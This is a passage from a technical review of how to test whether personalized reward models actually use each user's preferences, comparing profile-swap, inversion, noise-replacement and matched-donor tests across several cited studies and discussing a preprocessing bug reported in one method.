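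The test also checks only the encoder. If the vector changes sign but the decoder ignores it, the scores stay the same. Wang and colleagues checked the model's output by reversing past choices and counting the predictions that changed. A tester who runs both checks can tell whether the user's choices were lost in the encoder or in the decoder.

### Training a model to pass the inversion test

Kim and Kim turned the pattern from the working run into a training method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL). It adds a penalty that is smallest when the mean vectors for a user and the inverted user point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction:

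½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_inv)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_inv))

Here ℓ is the log variance, "inv" marks the inverted user, η is a weight, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 in opposite directions.

SPL also reshapes the encoder's normal distribution into a more complex one that can represent several distinct groups of users. The encoder produces an additional output, c, for the real history and c_inv for the inverted one. SPL uses (c − c_inv)/2, which changes sign under inversion, to shift the vector, and (c + c_inv)/2, which stays the same, to stretch or shrink it. The decoder then uses the vector to rescale and shift its representation of each response, which lets it reduce the vector's influence when the vector contains little information.

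Because SPL trains the encoder to reverse its means, a reversed mean is no longer strong evidence that the method has learned users' tastes. The method might have learned only to produce opposite vectors for opposite labels, so accuracy on new choices is the better test.

It is hard to tell how much each of these parts contributes. With four types of user, removing the cosine penalty lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 62.21 to 62.08 percent. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell more, from 61.56 to 58.53 percent.

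### Replacing the vector with noise

Kim and Kim checked for collapse in another way, by replacing the user's vector with random noise. For each pair, they computed

log p(chosen over rejected | prompt, z) − log p(chosen over rejected | prompt, ε)

where z is the user's vector and ε is a draw from the standard normal distribution. If the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.8 with the user's vector and 0.5 with noise, the difference is 0.47. If the vector makes no difference, the result is 0.

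With VPL, the difference stayed negligible throughout training. The encoder's means and log-variances carried some information early on but soon drifted to about 0, the values for a standard normal distribution. With SPL, the difference persisted. Kim and Kim plot these results as curves without giving average values, so the size of the benefit has to be estimated from the accuracy figures.

In VPL, noise is a sensible neutral replacement for a user's vector. The KL penalty pulls every user's vector towards the same distribution, so the decoder has probably seen similar vectors in training. This is less certain in a model that works well, because real users may occupy only a small part of the space and a random vector may fall outside it. Using another user's vector avoids that problem.

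Even a large difference doesn't show that the user vector was worth adding, which takes a comparison with a separately trained no-profile model.

### Vectors that vary without helping

A quicker check for collapse is to count active dimensions, the numbers in the vector that vary across the test data. Kim and Kim call a dimension active if the variance of its mean is above 0.005. Their vectors have 1,024 dimensions, and they report the percentage that are active. If none are active, every history produces the same mean vector.

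They applied this to simulated users who each care about one quality in a response. In the two-type setting, that quality is either helpfulness or honesty. The four-type setting adds instruction-following and truthfulness. GPT-4's ratings of the responses on these qualities determine which response each type of user chooses. The table gives averages over three training runs with the 3-billion-parameter model.

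| Users | Method | Active dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types | No user input | n/a | 57.07% |
| Four types | VPL | 0% | 57.03% |
| Four types | SPL | 82.32% | 61.56% |
| Two types | No user input | n/a | 62.25% |
| Two types | VPL | 88.22% | 62.37% |
| Two types | SPL | 93.07% | 63.28% |

With four types, VPL collapsed completely and was no more accurate than a model with no user input. SPL was 4.5 points more accurate. The 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with accuracy of 57.40 percent for no user input, 57.14 percent for VPL and 62.21 percent for SPL.

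With two types, 88 percent of VPL's dimensions were active, but its accuracy was only 0.12 points above that of the model with no user input, which is less than the variation between VPL's own training runs. A high share of active dimensions is therefore not enough to show that a model is personalizing successfully.

The low threshold helps explain this. A variance of 0.005 is a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the encoder stays close to the standard normal distribution, the random draw that produces the vector has a standard deviation of about 1. A dimension can therefore count as active even when the differences between users are tiny compared with the noise. The dimension may also vary with something other than taste, such as the length of the past responses.

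Other results from Kim and Kim also show a weak link between the share of active dimensions and accuracy. When users supplied only two to four past pairs, 31 percent of VPL's dimensions were active, but its accuracy was 56.92 percent, compared with 56.94 percent for no user input. Another test reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate careless users. SPL then had 82.62 percent of its dimensions active and an accuracy of 61.41 percent. Without the part of the decoder that adjusts the vector's influence, it still had 80.37 percent active, but its accuracy was 58.08 percent. So while a count of zero is good evidence of collapse, a high count is weak evidence that the vector improves predictions.

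SPL's own advantage may depend on the setting. Wang and colleagues ran VPL and SPL with smaller language models, of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. SPL beat a model with no user input by only 0.5 and 0.7 points with four types of user, and by 2.8 and 0.7 points with two. The model with no user input scored about 50 percent with two types of user, not 62 percent, so the test pairs were probably different and the results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that avoiding collapse does not guarantee a large gain.

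### Why opposite profiles can be too easy

A model that handles explicit opposites may still struggle with a realistic description of a person. The study by Pitis and colleagues uses paragraph-long profiles of five invented users. One user likes storytelling and poetic language but wants brief, direct answers on technical subjects, so a model has to work out which part of the profile applies to each prompt. The fine-tuned reward model averaged 80.3 percent across the five users, compared with 98.5 percent when it was given an explicit criterion.

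Some of that fall comes from the labels. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each invented user's choice by comparing the two responses, but its separate scores for the responses matched those labels only 73.8 percent of the time. The users also agreed on some pairs, so the test did not always reverse the preference.

In practice, the description may have to be inferred. The fine-tuned model averaged 63.7 percent when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the descriptions from two of each user's choices, and 76.2 percent when it wrote them from 32.

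Explicit criteria also let a model choose the correct response by matching words. In the pizza example, the response that fits the criterion about economic impact uses the word "economic" twice, and the other response never uses it. The scenario for the business student also mentions economic benefits, although scenarios were not supposed to state the criterion, so matching words could work there too.

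The same might happen with a word like "concise". A model could learn to favor short responses whenever the word appears in the profile, regardless of the rest of the sentence. One way to check is to use the word in two profiles that call for opposite choices, such as "She likes concise answers" and "She finds concise answers unhelpful". A model that reacts only to "concise" would get exactly one of them right. A profile that expresses a preference for short answers without the word, such as "She stops reading after two sentences", would test whether the model misses the preference when the expected word is absent.

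The most serious limitation is that reversal data rewards a model for always following the profile. Suppose the nurse asks how many milligrams there are in a gram. Response A explains in a paragraph that there are 1,000, and response B says only "100". Her preference for short answers shouldn't matter, because B is wrong. The same applies when a profile lists a preference for confident answers but a question about mixing medicines needs a warning. Preference-reversal data contains few such cases because the researchers removed prompts with an explicitly correct answer.

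*PairPref* (2026) addresses this problem for language models that remember a user's preferences, though not for reward models. Each test pairs a situation where a remembered preference should guide the answer with one where the model should set it aside. The main score is how often the model uses the preference when it should, minus how often it uses it when it shouldn't. A model that always or never uses the preference scores 0, and one that uses it every time it should and never when it shouldn't scores 100.

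About half of the situations where the preference applies also include a distracting detail, to check that the model doesn't drop the preference whenever something unusual appears. *PairPref* also counts how often a model uses the preference in both situations of a pair, as it would if it applied the preference regardless of context.

A tester could check a reward model in a similar way, by pairing both the nurse's and the engineer's profiles with the basil question and the question about milligrams. The model would pass only if it changed its choice with the profile on the basil question and picked the correct answer for both users on the milligrams question. A model that ignores profiles would fail the basil question, and a model that always favors short answers for the nurse would fail the milligrams question.

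## Does a drop after a swap show that the model used the person, or only the topic?

Another user's history usually covers different subjects and reflects different tastes. A random swap changes both, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy.

Suppose the orchid grower from earlier, who likes short answers, asks what compound interest is. Response A explains it in two sentences, with a growing plant as the example. Response B takes 300 words, with a football club's debts as the example. She picks A because it is short. One reward model has learned her taste for short answers, and another favors responses that mention plants, so both predict her choice correctly. The table shows which response each model would prefer after a swap.

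| Donor | Model that uses taste | Model that uses topic |
|---|---|---|
| Orchid grower who likes short answers | A | A |
| Orchid grower who likes long answers | B | A |
| Football fan who likes short answers | A | B |
| Football fan who likes long answers | B | B |

A random donor usually has different interests from the user and, on a conflict pair, also wants a different answer, like the football fan who likes long answers. Both models then switch to B, and their accuracy drops by the same amount. To tell the models apart, the tester needs a donor who shares either the user's interests or her taste, but not both.

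### How much of a random swap's effect comes from topic

Romanova and colleagues measured this with their news classifier, which is not a reward model. The classifier uses Qwen2.5-3B, a language model whose weights stay fixed. A separate trained network compresses six of the user's earlier articles into eight vectors, which the language model receives along with the article to classify. The test covers 1,605 articles from 323 users. Always guessing the most common category would be right 47.6 percent of the time.

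To find donors with similar histories, they computed an embedding of each article, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts about similar things have similar embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of each user's six articles and compared users by the cosine of the angle between their averages, which is 1 when the averages point the same way.

The random donors came from a derangement, a shuffle in which no user keeps their own history, and had an average similarity of 0.834. For the similar donors, Romanova and colleagues used the derangement with the highest total similarity, which raised the average to 0.900. Each history went to exactly one user, so some users didn't get their closest match.

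They also built composites, artificial histories made from several other users' articles, to get closer to the target user than any real donor could. For each composite, they took the 400 articles from other users that were closest to the target user's average. They then picked six one at a time, always adding the article that brought the composite's average closest to the target's. This raised the similarity to 0.948. In a stricter version, the label-matched composite, each article also had to have the same news category as the one it replaced. The six articles in these composites came from 5.8 different users on average.

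| History the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% |
| Label-matched composite | 78.4% |
| Composite | 78.2% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| User's own category labels, without the articles | 76.7% |
| Similar donor's | 75.8% |
| Masked at test time | 74.5% |
| Random donor's | 69.2% |
| Random donor's category labels, without the articles | 68.0% |

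The penalty was 10.1 points with a random donor's history, 3.6 with a similar donor's, and 0.9 with a label-matched composite. The 0.9 is uncertain, because one method of calculating its 95 percent interval gives 0.1 to 1.8 points and another gives −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero. So most of the penalty for a random swap disappears when the replacement history covers the right subjects, even though none of that history comes from the user.

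The user's own history adds only 2.3 points over the no-profile model, and a label-matched composite adds about 1.4, so strangers' articles on the right subjects provide more than half the benefit. Masking histories at test time overstates their value. By that measure, a similar donor's history appears to add 1.2 points, but the model does 1.3 points worse with that history than a model trained without any.

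Whether a replacement history comes from one real person seems to matter little. Romanova and colleagues built another set of composites with about the same similarity as the similar donors, and accuracy was 75.8 percent with both.

### What the classifier takes from a history

The experiment with category labels shows more directly what the classifier responds to. The classifier received only six labels, such as "politics" or "sports", and no article text. Its accuracy was 8.7 points higher with the user's own labels than with a random donor's. This gap is 86 percent of the gap with full histories.

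That doesn't mean the labels provide 86 percent of the benefit of a history, because even with the user's own labels, the model was 0.4 points less accurate than the no-profile model. It had also never received bare labels in training, which may have lowered its accuracy.

The benefit of a history depended on whether it included the category of the article to classify. The user's own history raised accuracy by 9.7 points over masking when it included that category, but accuracy was 0.7 points lower than with masking when it didn't. On the 183 articles whose category appeared in the similar donor's history but not in the user's own, the model did 4.6 points better with the donor's history, so for those articles a history with the right topic helped more than one from the right person.

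The model does more than copy the most common category in the history, since that would be right only 43.6 percent of the time. It seems to combine the categories in the history with the article's text.

Among random donors, the penalty also shrank as similarity rose, by about 1.2 points for each additional 0.01 of cosine similarity. There was no clear trend among the similar donors, so extrapolating to a perfect match would be unsafe.

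The main pattern held in several checks. With a different embedding model, the gap was 4.0 points for similar donors and 1.7 for composites, compared with 3.6 and 1.2 originally. When the language model received the histories as ordinary text, with no training on the task, its accuracy was 66.2 percent with the user's own history, 63.9 with a similar donor's, 60.7 with no history and 58.3 with a random donor's.

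These results probably overstate how much topic matters in a typical reward model. A news article's category depends mostly on what the article is about, so there may be little personal taste for the model to learn. In a preference pair, both responses usually address the same topic, so personal taste can affect the choice more.

On four other tasks, Romanova and colleagues found that the model did almost equally well with a person's own history and a random one. For example, when the model chose which of two papers an author had cited, it was 67.1 percent accurate with the author's own history and 67.0 percent with a random one. They therefore built no matched donors for those tasks.

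They also acknowledge that the benchmark has since replaced its news task, that they used only six articles from longer histories, and that their matching doesn't separate topic from writing style or shared preferences.

### Users the model has already met

All 323 users in the main test also appeared in the training data, so the model may have learned to recognize them by their histories. Recognizing them would help it predict their categories, because always guessing each user's most frequent category from the training data would be right 67.5 percent of the time.

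To test this, Romanova and colleagues split the users in half. They trained models on each half, with three runs per half, and tested them on both. The table shows how many points more accurate the models were with a user's own history than with each replacement, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Replacement | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Random donor | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
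| Similar donor | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Label-matched composite | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| Masked history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

For unseen users, a random swap still lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, but accuracy was only 0.8 points higher with the user's own history than with a masked one. Most of the 7.9-point drop came from the harm done by a history on the wrong subjects, so the random swap alone would overstate how well the model had learned to serve new users.

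The smaller advantage over similar donors fits the idea that the models had partly memorized their training users. But the intervals are wide enough to include a modest benefit for unseen users. Each model also trained on only half the users, so it had fewer examples of how histories relate to categories. Romanova and colleagues didn't train a no-profile model on each half, so we don't know the true gain for unseen users.

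A small experiment on tagging movies gave a similar result. On 692 requests from unseen users, the model was 50.0 percent accurate with the user's own history, 50.1 percent with a similar donor's, 50.3 percent with a composite and 49.6 percent with a random donor's. Masking the history lowered accuracy to 45.1 percent. Having some history helped, but it didn't seem to matter whose. This was a single training run, again with no no-profile model for comparison, so the drop with masking may overstate the benefit.

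### Replacing one record at a time

Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to the individual records that their method selects for a text-generating model. Each record has a context, such as a news article, and an action, such as the headline the user wrote for it. They match these with other users' records using only what existed before the user acted: the task, the content and length of the context, its relevance to the current request, and the date where there is one. The matched article therefore resembles the user's, but its headline can be in a completely different style.

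They then measure how much more the user's own record helps than the matched ones do. Let ℓ(S) be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the text the user actually wrote when it has the profile S. The specificity of record r is

[ℓ(S) − ℓ(S without r)]₊ − average over donors of [ℓ(S with the donor's record instead of r) − ℓ(S without r)]₊

Here [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The average covers three matched records, and a profile's specificity is the average over its records.

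Suppose the user's own record raises the log-probability by 0.05, and the three matched donors' records change it by 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02. The negative change counts as zero, so the donors' average is about 0.013 and the specificity is about 0.037. If the −0.02 counted in full, as it would in an ordinary profile swap, the specificity would rise to about 0.043, and the user's record would look more personal only because one donor's record was harmful.

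Liu and colleagues compared the user's own profile with five altered versions. The quality index in the table combines results on six tasks, scaled so that the user's own profile scores 100. The gain is the increase in log-probability per token over an empty profile.

| Profile | Quality index | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 100.0 | 0.041 |
| Record from a matched donor | 99.1 | 0.024 |
| Actions shuffled between contexts | 98.7 | 0.018 |
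| Ownership labels reassigned | 98.6 | 0.011 |
| Record from a random user | 98.5 | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 |

Matched records kept 59 percent of the gain, and random users' records kept 29 percent. So a good part of what a record contributes comes from its topic, but some of it is specific to the user. However, the differences in quality are small, and the table gives no margins of error.

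The model still did slightly better with another user's whole profile than with an empty one. That profile may have served as examples of the kind of output the task required.

Reassigning the ownership labels gave a puzzling result. Liu and colleagues describe this as a check on the matching procedure that leaves the records' contents unchanged. If the generator had received the same text, its predictions should not have changed, but the gain fell to about the level for random users' records. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop, so this check provides little reassurance.

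Matching also limits which records the test covers. Only 87.5 percent of the selected records had three acceptable matches, and the comparison excludes the rest. Records on unusual subjects are probably the hardest to match, and they may also be among the most personal. Liu and colleagues say that their measure estimates the effect of replacing records for this generator, not the causal effect of a user's identity.

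### Evidence that the right owner matters more than the topic

In *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) varied the owner and topic of a record separately. They gave Flan-T5-base, a small language model, one past record from either the user's own records or a pool of all users' records, chosen either at random or for its relevance to the request.

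Relevant records from the general pool improved results on two tasks, tagging movies and writing titles for academic papers, but worsened results on the other four. Relevant records from the user's own history improved results on almost every task and generally worked best. Wu and colleagues conclude that a record on a similar topic helps mainly when it also belongs to the right user.

This need not contradict the news results, because the two experiments tested different things. According to Romanova and colleagues, Wu and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of record. A model trained on strangers' records can learn to ignore them if they don't help. The news experiment instead gave strangers' histories to a model that had learned to rely on users' own histories.

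Wu and colleagues also tested which part of a record matters by combining past inputs from one source with past outputs from another. The user's outputs, such as the titles they had written, contributed most. The inputs mattered little, and it usually didn't matter whether each output was paired with the right input. Product ratings were an exception, presumably because a score of 4 reveals little without the review it belongs to.

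Like product ratings, the "chosen" and "rejected" marks in a preference history mean nothing without the responses they refer to. A tester who builds a replacement history from past response pairs should therefore keep each pair together with its marks. The results of Liu and colleagues also suggest caution about separating the parts of a record, since shuffling actions between contexts removed more than half the gain.

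### When a similar donor does more harm

In *PRIME*, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025) report the opposite pattern from the news experiment. They used posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The model had to pick out the replies that had persuaded each post's author. Its profile of an author consisted of a written summary and a set of weight adjustments trained on the author's history.

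Zhang and colleagues replaced both parts with those of donors at four levels of similarity to the original author, based on what each had posted. The model did best with the author's own profile and worst with the profiles of similar authors. It partly recovered with the profiles of dissimilar authors.

Their explanation is that two people can post about the same subjects but find different arguments persuasive. When the profile comes from a similar donor, the model confidently applies the wrong person's preferences. When the donor is dissimilar, the learned preferences have little to do with the post, so the model relies on its general knowledge instead.

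This is plausible, and would explain why the news results differ. In the news task, a donor who writes about the same subjects helps the model choose the right category. On the forum, all candidate replies answer the same post, so topic alone does little to distinguish a persuasive reply from an unpersuasive one. Preference pairs are more like the forum, so matching donors on topic could make a swap a more sensitive test of a reward model.

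But the evidence is limited, because the test has only 133 posts by 41 authors. Averaging over ten runs reduces the effect of the model's randomness but doesn't make up for the small number of people. The same person can also be the closest match for several authors, so a few unusual donors could strongly affect the result.

### A large swap penalty with no benefit

Even a swap between matched users can produce a large gap when personalization makes the model worse. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found this in recommendation systems for short videos in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026). These systems judge a video partly by separate kinds of information, such as images, music and text. Some weight these differently for each user, on the theory that one person cares more about music and another about images.

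Zheng and colleagues compared personal weights with a single set of weights for everyone, and also swapped personal weights between users with similar levels of activity. On one dataset of 27,285 users, a method with personal weights ranked pairs of videos 0.69 points less accurately than the single set did. But swapping its weights between users lowered its accuracy by 4.64 points, so the swap result alone would have made the method look highly personalized.

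They traced the penalty to the method's use of one vector both to compute its weights and to represent the user's general taste in videos. When they gave the weights a separate vector, the swap penalty almost disappeared, but the method still had no consistent advantage over a single set of weights. Presumably, the two parts that shared a vector had adapted to each other during training, so replacing one of them disrupted the system.

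A reward model with learned user vectors could have the same problem if the vector feeds several parts of the network. If the tester swaps the vector in only one place, the model receives a mix of two users' vectors. Swapping it everywhere avoids that mismatch. Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting the swap gap alongside the gain over the best version without personal weights.

### When topic is part of the user's taste

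Matching on topic can also remove real information about what a user wants. The orchid grower may enjoy examples about plants, and someone who often asks about medicine may want more technical answers to medical questions than most people do. A donor with the same interests may share these preferences, and then even a perfect reward model should make the same choice for both users.

Suppose users disagree with random donors on 30 percent of pairs but with topic-matched donors on only 10 percent. Suppose also that on these conflict pairs, a reward model correctly predicts the choice of the person whose profile it receives 80 percent of the time. The earlier formula, gap = d × (2a − 1), gives an accuracy gap of 18 points for random donors and 6 for matched ones. The gap shrinks by two thirds even though the model uses taste equally well in both cases.

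If the gap for matched donors were 1 point instead, the model would be predicting only 55 percent of the choices on those conflict pairs, barely better than chance, which would be good evidence that it relied mostly on topic. Testers should therefore report how often users disagree with each kind of donor, because the accuracy gaps are hard to compare without those rates.

The news experiment can't make this correction because it doesn't record which category a donor would have given the user's article. Its small gaps for composites could mean that the model used only the topic, or that people with such similar histories would make the same choices. Matching too closely can also make the test less informative. In the movie experiment, the average similarity was 0.977 for similar donors and 0.994 for composites, so the replacements may have differed too little from the originals to change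 many predictions.

Whether a model uses topic or taste matters when people with the same interests want different answers, or when a developer claims the model has learned an individual's preferences. For some other purposes, it doesn't matter. If a user's interests predict the choices of new users, a developer may reasonably want the reward model to use them.

### Building matched donors for preference pairs

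The main rule for preference data is to match donors on the prompts users were given, not the responses they chose, because matching on chosen responses would select donors with the same taste. For a profile made of past choices, the tester can average the embeddings of each user's past prompts and assign donors as in the news experiment. It also helps to match the number of past pairs and the typical response length.

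A written profile needs more care because one sentence can contain both topic and taste. The tester can match profiles on occupation and interests but not on statements such as "likes short answers". The reverse test is also easy with written profiles, since the tester can give the football fan the orchid grower's taste and check that the model still prefers the short response.

The tester should assign donors before looking at their choices on the test pairs, and then divide the pairs into conflict pairs and agreement pairs. Romanova and colleagues warn against using the correct answer to construct a donor. If a tester picks donors because they chose B on a particular pair, some will have chosen B by accident. Their profiles won't predict that choice, so a good model will seem to ignore the profiles.

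The closest possible topic match is the user's own history with the "chosen" and "rejected" marks reversed. The topics stay the same, so a model that uses only the topics should not change its choice. Relying on topics alone would fit the low flip rate that Wang and colleagues found in reward models that read past choices as text. Profiles from matched donors are a useful second test because they come from real people.

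Composite profiles should be more informative for preference pairs than they were for news. A composite made from six people's choices on similar prompts keeps the user's topics but mixes the tastes of those six people. Swapping it in should hardly change the margin of a model that uses only topic, but should move a model that uses taste towards the response that people with those interests usually prefer.

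A history that contains only the past prompts, without responses or choices, is the equivalent of the category labels. If replacing the user's prompts with a random donor's lowers accuracy about as much as replacing the whole history, topic could explain most of the gap. As with empty profiles, some of the training examples should ideally use this prompts-only format.

Suppose a reward model is 76 percent accurate on unseen users when given their own profiles, 70 percent with matched donors' profiles and 64 percent with random donors' profiles. A model given no profile is 74 percent accurate. If users and matched donors disagree on 10 percent of pairs, the 6-point drop from the matched swap means the model correctly predicts about 80 percent of users' choices on those pairs. The model has learned something about taste beyond topic, but the profiles improve accuracy by only 2 points over the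 no-profile model, a sixth of the 12-point drop from a random swap.

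## How can a test tell a model that ignores its users from users who do not differ?

If a tester swaps profiles across a thousand users and the reward model's accuracy stays at 67 percent, the model may be ignoring the profiles, or the users may all want the same answers. In the second case, even a model that used profiles perfectly would be just as accurate after the swap, because an engineer's profile would lead it to the same choice as a nurse's.

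A zero gap has two other possible causes. The profiles may leave out whatever the users differ in, for example by giving the nurse's age and region but not her taste for short answers. Or her past choices may reflect that taste but be too few for the model to learn it. All four causes produce the same gap, so the tester needs other evidence to distinguish them.

| Explanation for a zero gap | How to check it | Result that supports it |
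|---|---|---|
| The model ignores profiles | Add a known preference to the data and retrain | The gap stays near zero |
| The users agree | Have several people judge the same pairs, some of them twice | People disagree with each other hardly more than with their own earlier choices |
| The profiles omit the difference | State the users' tastes in the profiles | A gap appears |
| There is too little data per user | Collect more choices from each user | The gap grows |

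### Separating shared taste from personal taste

Eldagla and colleagues designed a method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), in which the personal part of a reward model is easy to remove. It starts from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, whose weights stay fixed. That model turns each prompt and response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Like LoRe, on which it builds, RBD learns a small set of shared scoring functions and weights them for each user. Here each function is a direction in this space, and user u's reward is:

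r(x, y, u) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δᵤ)

Here e is the embedding, V holds the directions, w̄ is a list of weights that all users share, and δᵤ is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. Training fits all of these together to people's choices, with penalties that keep both the shared and the personal parts small.

Suppose one direction measures detail and the shared weight on it is 0.5. If the nurse's deviation is −0.9, her weight is −0.4, so a more detailed answer gets a lower score for her. LoRe can't do this with the same direction because its weights are never negative.

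Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves a model with one ranking for everyone. Comparing its accuracy with the full model's shows what the personal terms add. Eldagla and colleagues also scored each user's test pairs with three directions: one fitted to that user, one fitted to a randomly chosen other user, and one fitted to the whole population. Comparing the user's own direction with the other user's is a profile-swap test.

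### No sign of personal taste in two large datasets

They applied this to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by about 15,000 people in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 users, with a median of 225 English-language pairs per user. From PRISM they took 1,029 users, but with only about a tenth as much data per user.

A user's own direction did no better than another user's on either dataset. The reported advantage is "approximately 0.00", so the actual gap could be up to about half a percentage point. On Community Alignment, removing the personal terms changed accuracy by 0.07 points, with a margin of 0.19.

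On Community Alignment, the shared part raised accuracy from the original reward model's 64.0 percent to about 67 percent, and it helped new users about as much as those in the training data. So the embeddings contained information about people's choices that the original model hadn't used, but RBD found none that was specific to a person.

The penalty on the personal terms could have kept them from helping by shrinking them to zero. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and the personal terms never helped. They also looked separately at the 141 users with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250, and found no gain in either group. A shortage of data is therefore a less likely explanation for the Community Alignment result, though 250 choices may still be too few to learn a subtle taste.

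The result was the same for new users. The researchers kept the directions and shared weights fixed and fitted only the personal terms for 60 unseen users. Personalizing lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with five pairs per user and by 0.5 points with 50, and it never improved on the shared weights alone at any amount of data they tried.

### Testing whether the method could have found a difference

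Eldagla and colleagues ran two positive controls, which are cases where the tester knows that users differ, so a working method should find a gap.

The first used 60 invented users with different likes and dislikes across ten qualities of a response. A language model wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, one strong and one weak example of each quality. Every user chose among these same responses. If each user had been given separate responses, a model could have succeeded by favoring any tailored response, which is also a weakness of the training pairs of Tao and colleagues.

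Opposite choices occurred on 37 percent of the distinct response pairs. The table shows accuracy for one split of the data into training and test prompts.

| What scored the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 48.0% |
| One global direction | 52.2% |
| Another user's direction | 57.7% |
| User's own direction | 91.1% |
| The direction that generated the choices | 100% |

The advantage of a user's own direction over another user's was 33 points here and averaged 40 points over four runs.

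An average gap of 40 points is possible even though disagreement between user and donor limits the gap and users conflict on only 37 percent of pairs. The 37 percent is a share of distinct pairs, and each user judged only about 240 of the 11,400 possible ones. Two randomly chosen users probably disagreed on nearly half of the pairs in their tests, since no single direction did much better than chance.

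This control also exposed a fault in LoRe's design. With one direction, LoRe was only 50.9 percent accurate, because it must then give everyone the same ranking. RBD reached 89.0 percent with one direction, and LoRe needed two to match it. A tester who ran only one-direction LoRe might have concluded that these users had no consistent tastes.

For the second control, the researchers added an artificial preference to the real PRISM data. They picked a direction in the embedding space and split the users into two groups. They then moved the embedding of the chosen response, relative to the rejected one, forward along that direction in one group's pairs and backward in the other's. One global direction can't predict both groups' choices from this change, but a method that learns which group a user belongs to can.

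With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 53.9 to 82.7 percent. Users' own directions were 87.7 percent accurate, compared with 57.3 percent for the global direction. The results were almost the same when the added direction represented confidence or fluency instead of being random.

### What the controls leave open

These controls rule out some simple explanations for the zero gap. The RBD procedure can learn opposite tastes, and 15 pairs per user can be enough. The first control also has roughly as much data per user as Community Alignment.

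But both controls used strong planted preferences. The weakest one added to PRISM was half as long as the typical difference between the embeddings of two responses. If those differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference along any one direction would be 1/64 of the total length, so the added preference would be about 32 times larger than the typical difference along its direction. Real embeddings are less even, so the ratio could be much smaller for some directions. Still, a person's mild liking for examples about plants would probably be far weaker than the planted preferences.

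Making the added preference eight times stronger didn't raise accuracy, so the method had already reached its limit with the weakest preference tested. Eldagla and colleagues don't report tests between that strength and zero, which would show how weak a preference the method can detect.

The preferences in both controls were also easy to represent, because each was a direction in the same embedding space that RBD searches. If the nurse likes short answers at work and long ones at home, no single direction captures that unless the fixed reward model already distinguishes the two situations in a suitable way. Retraining the whole model might reveal preferences that RBD can't find.

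Finally, the PRISM control had only two kinds of user. The method could learn the direction by pooling data from hundreds of people, and then needed each person's 15 pairs only to work out their group. Learning a thousand distinct tastes would take much more data. Even with the 60 invented users, about half of the directions that RBD learned were closer to another user's true taste than to that of the intended user. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge these limits and claim only that their method found no reliable benefit.

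### The reported bug in LoRe's preprocessing

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had reported that its method was 71.0 percent accurate on the same PRISM data, compared with 62.5 percent for one shared reward function.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found that it formatted the chosen response in each pair as plain text and the rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. After they formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, roughly the accuracy of the original reward model.

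They found a second error. The code was supposed to keep the learned directions close to the original model's scoring direction, but it loaded part of an unrelated internal layer instead. They corrected both errors before comparing LoRe with RBD.

Eldagla and colleagues attribute LoRe's higher published accuracies to the formatting bug, citing private correspondence with LoRe's authors, who don't appear to have commented publicly. The size of the effect is unclear. The published figure was 71 percent, not 98, so the original experiment must have differed from the run Eldagla and colleagues describe. The shared reward function also used the same embeddings as LoRe and could have exploited the same punctuation, so the bug alone doesn't explain why LoRe did better. The 8.5-point gain is best treated as unconfirmed.

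The problem could also affect later studies that compare their methods with LoRe, but only if those studies reused the faulty preprocessing. Lee and colleagues, for instance, use LoRe as a baseline on PRISM.

A bug like this can also produce a zero gap by itself. If punctuation reveals 98 percent of the answers, the right profile can add at most two points, however much the users differ. Eldagla and colleagues report that all of LoRe's learned directions converged on the formatting clue, which would leave every user with nearly the same ranking. A tester who finds no gap but surprisingly high accuracy should therefore read some of the formatted inputs before drawing conclusions about the users.

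### Where personalization did help

*When Personalization Meets Reality* compares eight methods on three datasets and finds large gains on some of them. It also measures how often the users in each dataset disagree.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs with at least 30% dissent | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
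| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, where the simulated users have opposite preferences by design. On TL;DR, where people chose between summaries of Reddit posts, nearly all the methods did about as well as a single reward model for everyone.

The last column helps explain this. A perfect model of the majority's choices would be right 81 to 87 percent of the time for the TL;DR annotators. The paper estimates that people repeat their own choices at most 90 percent of the time, so perfect personalization could add only about 3 to 9 percentage points, and a real method would add less.

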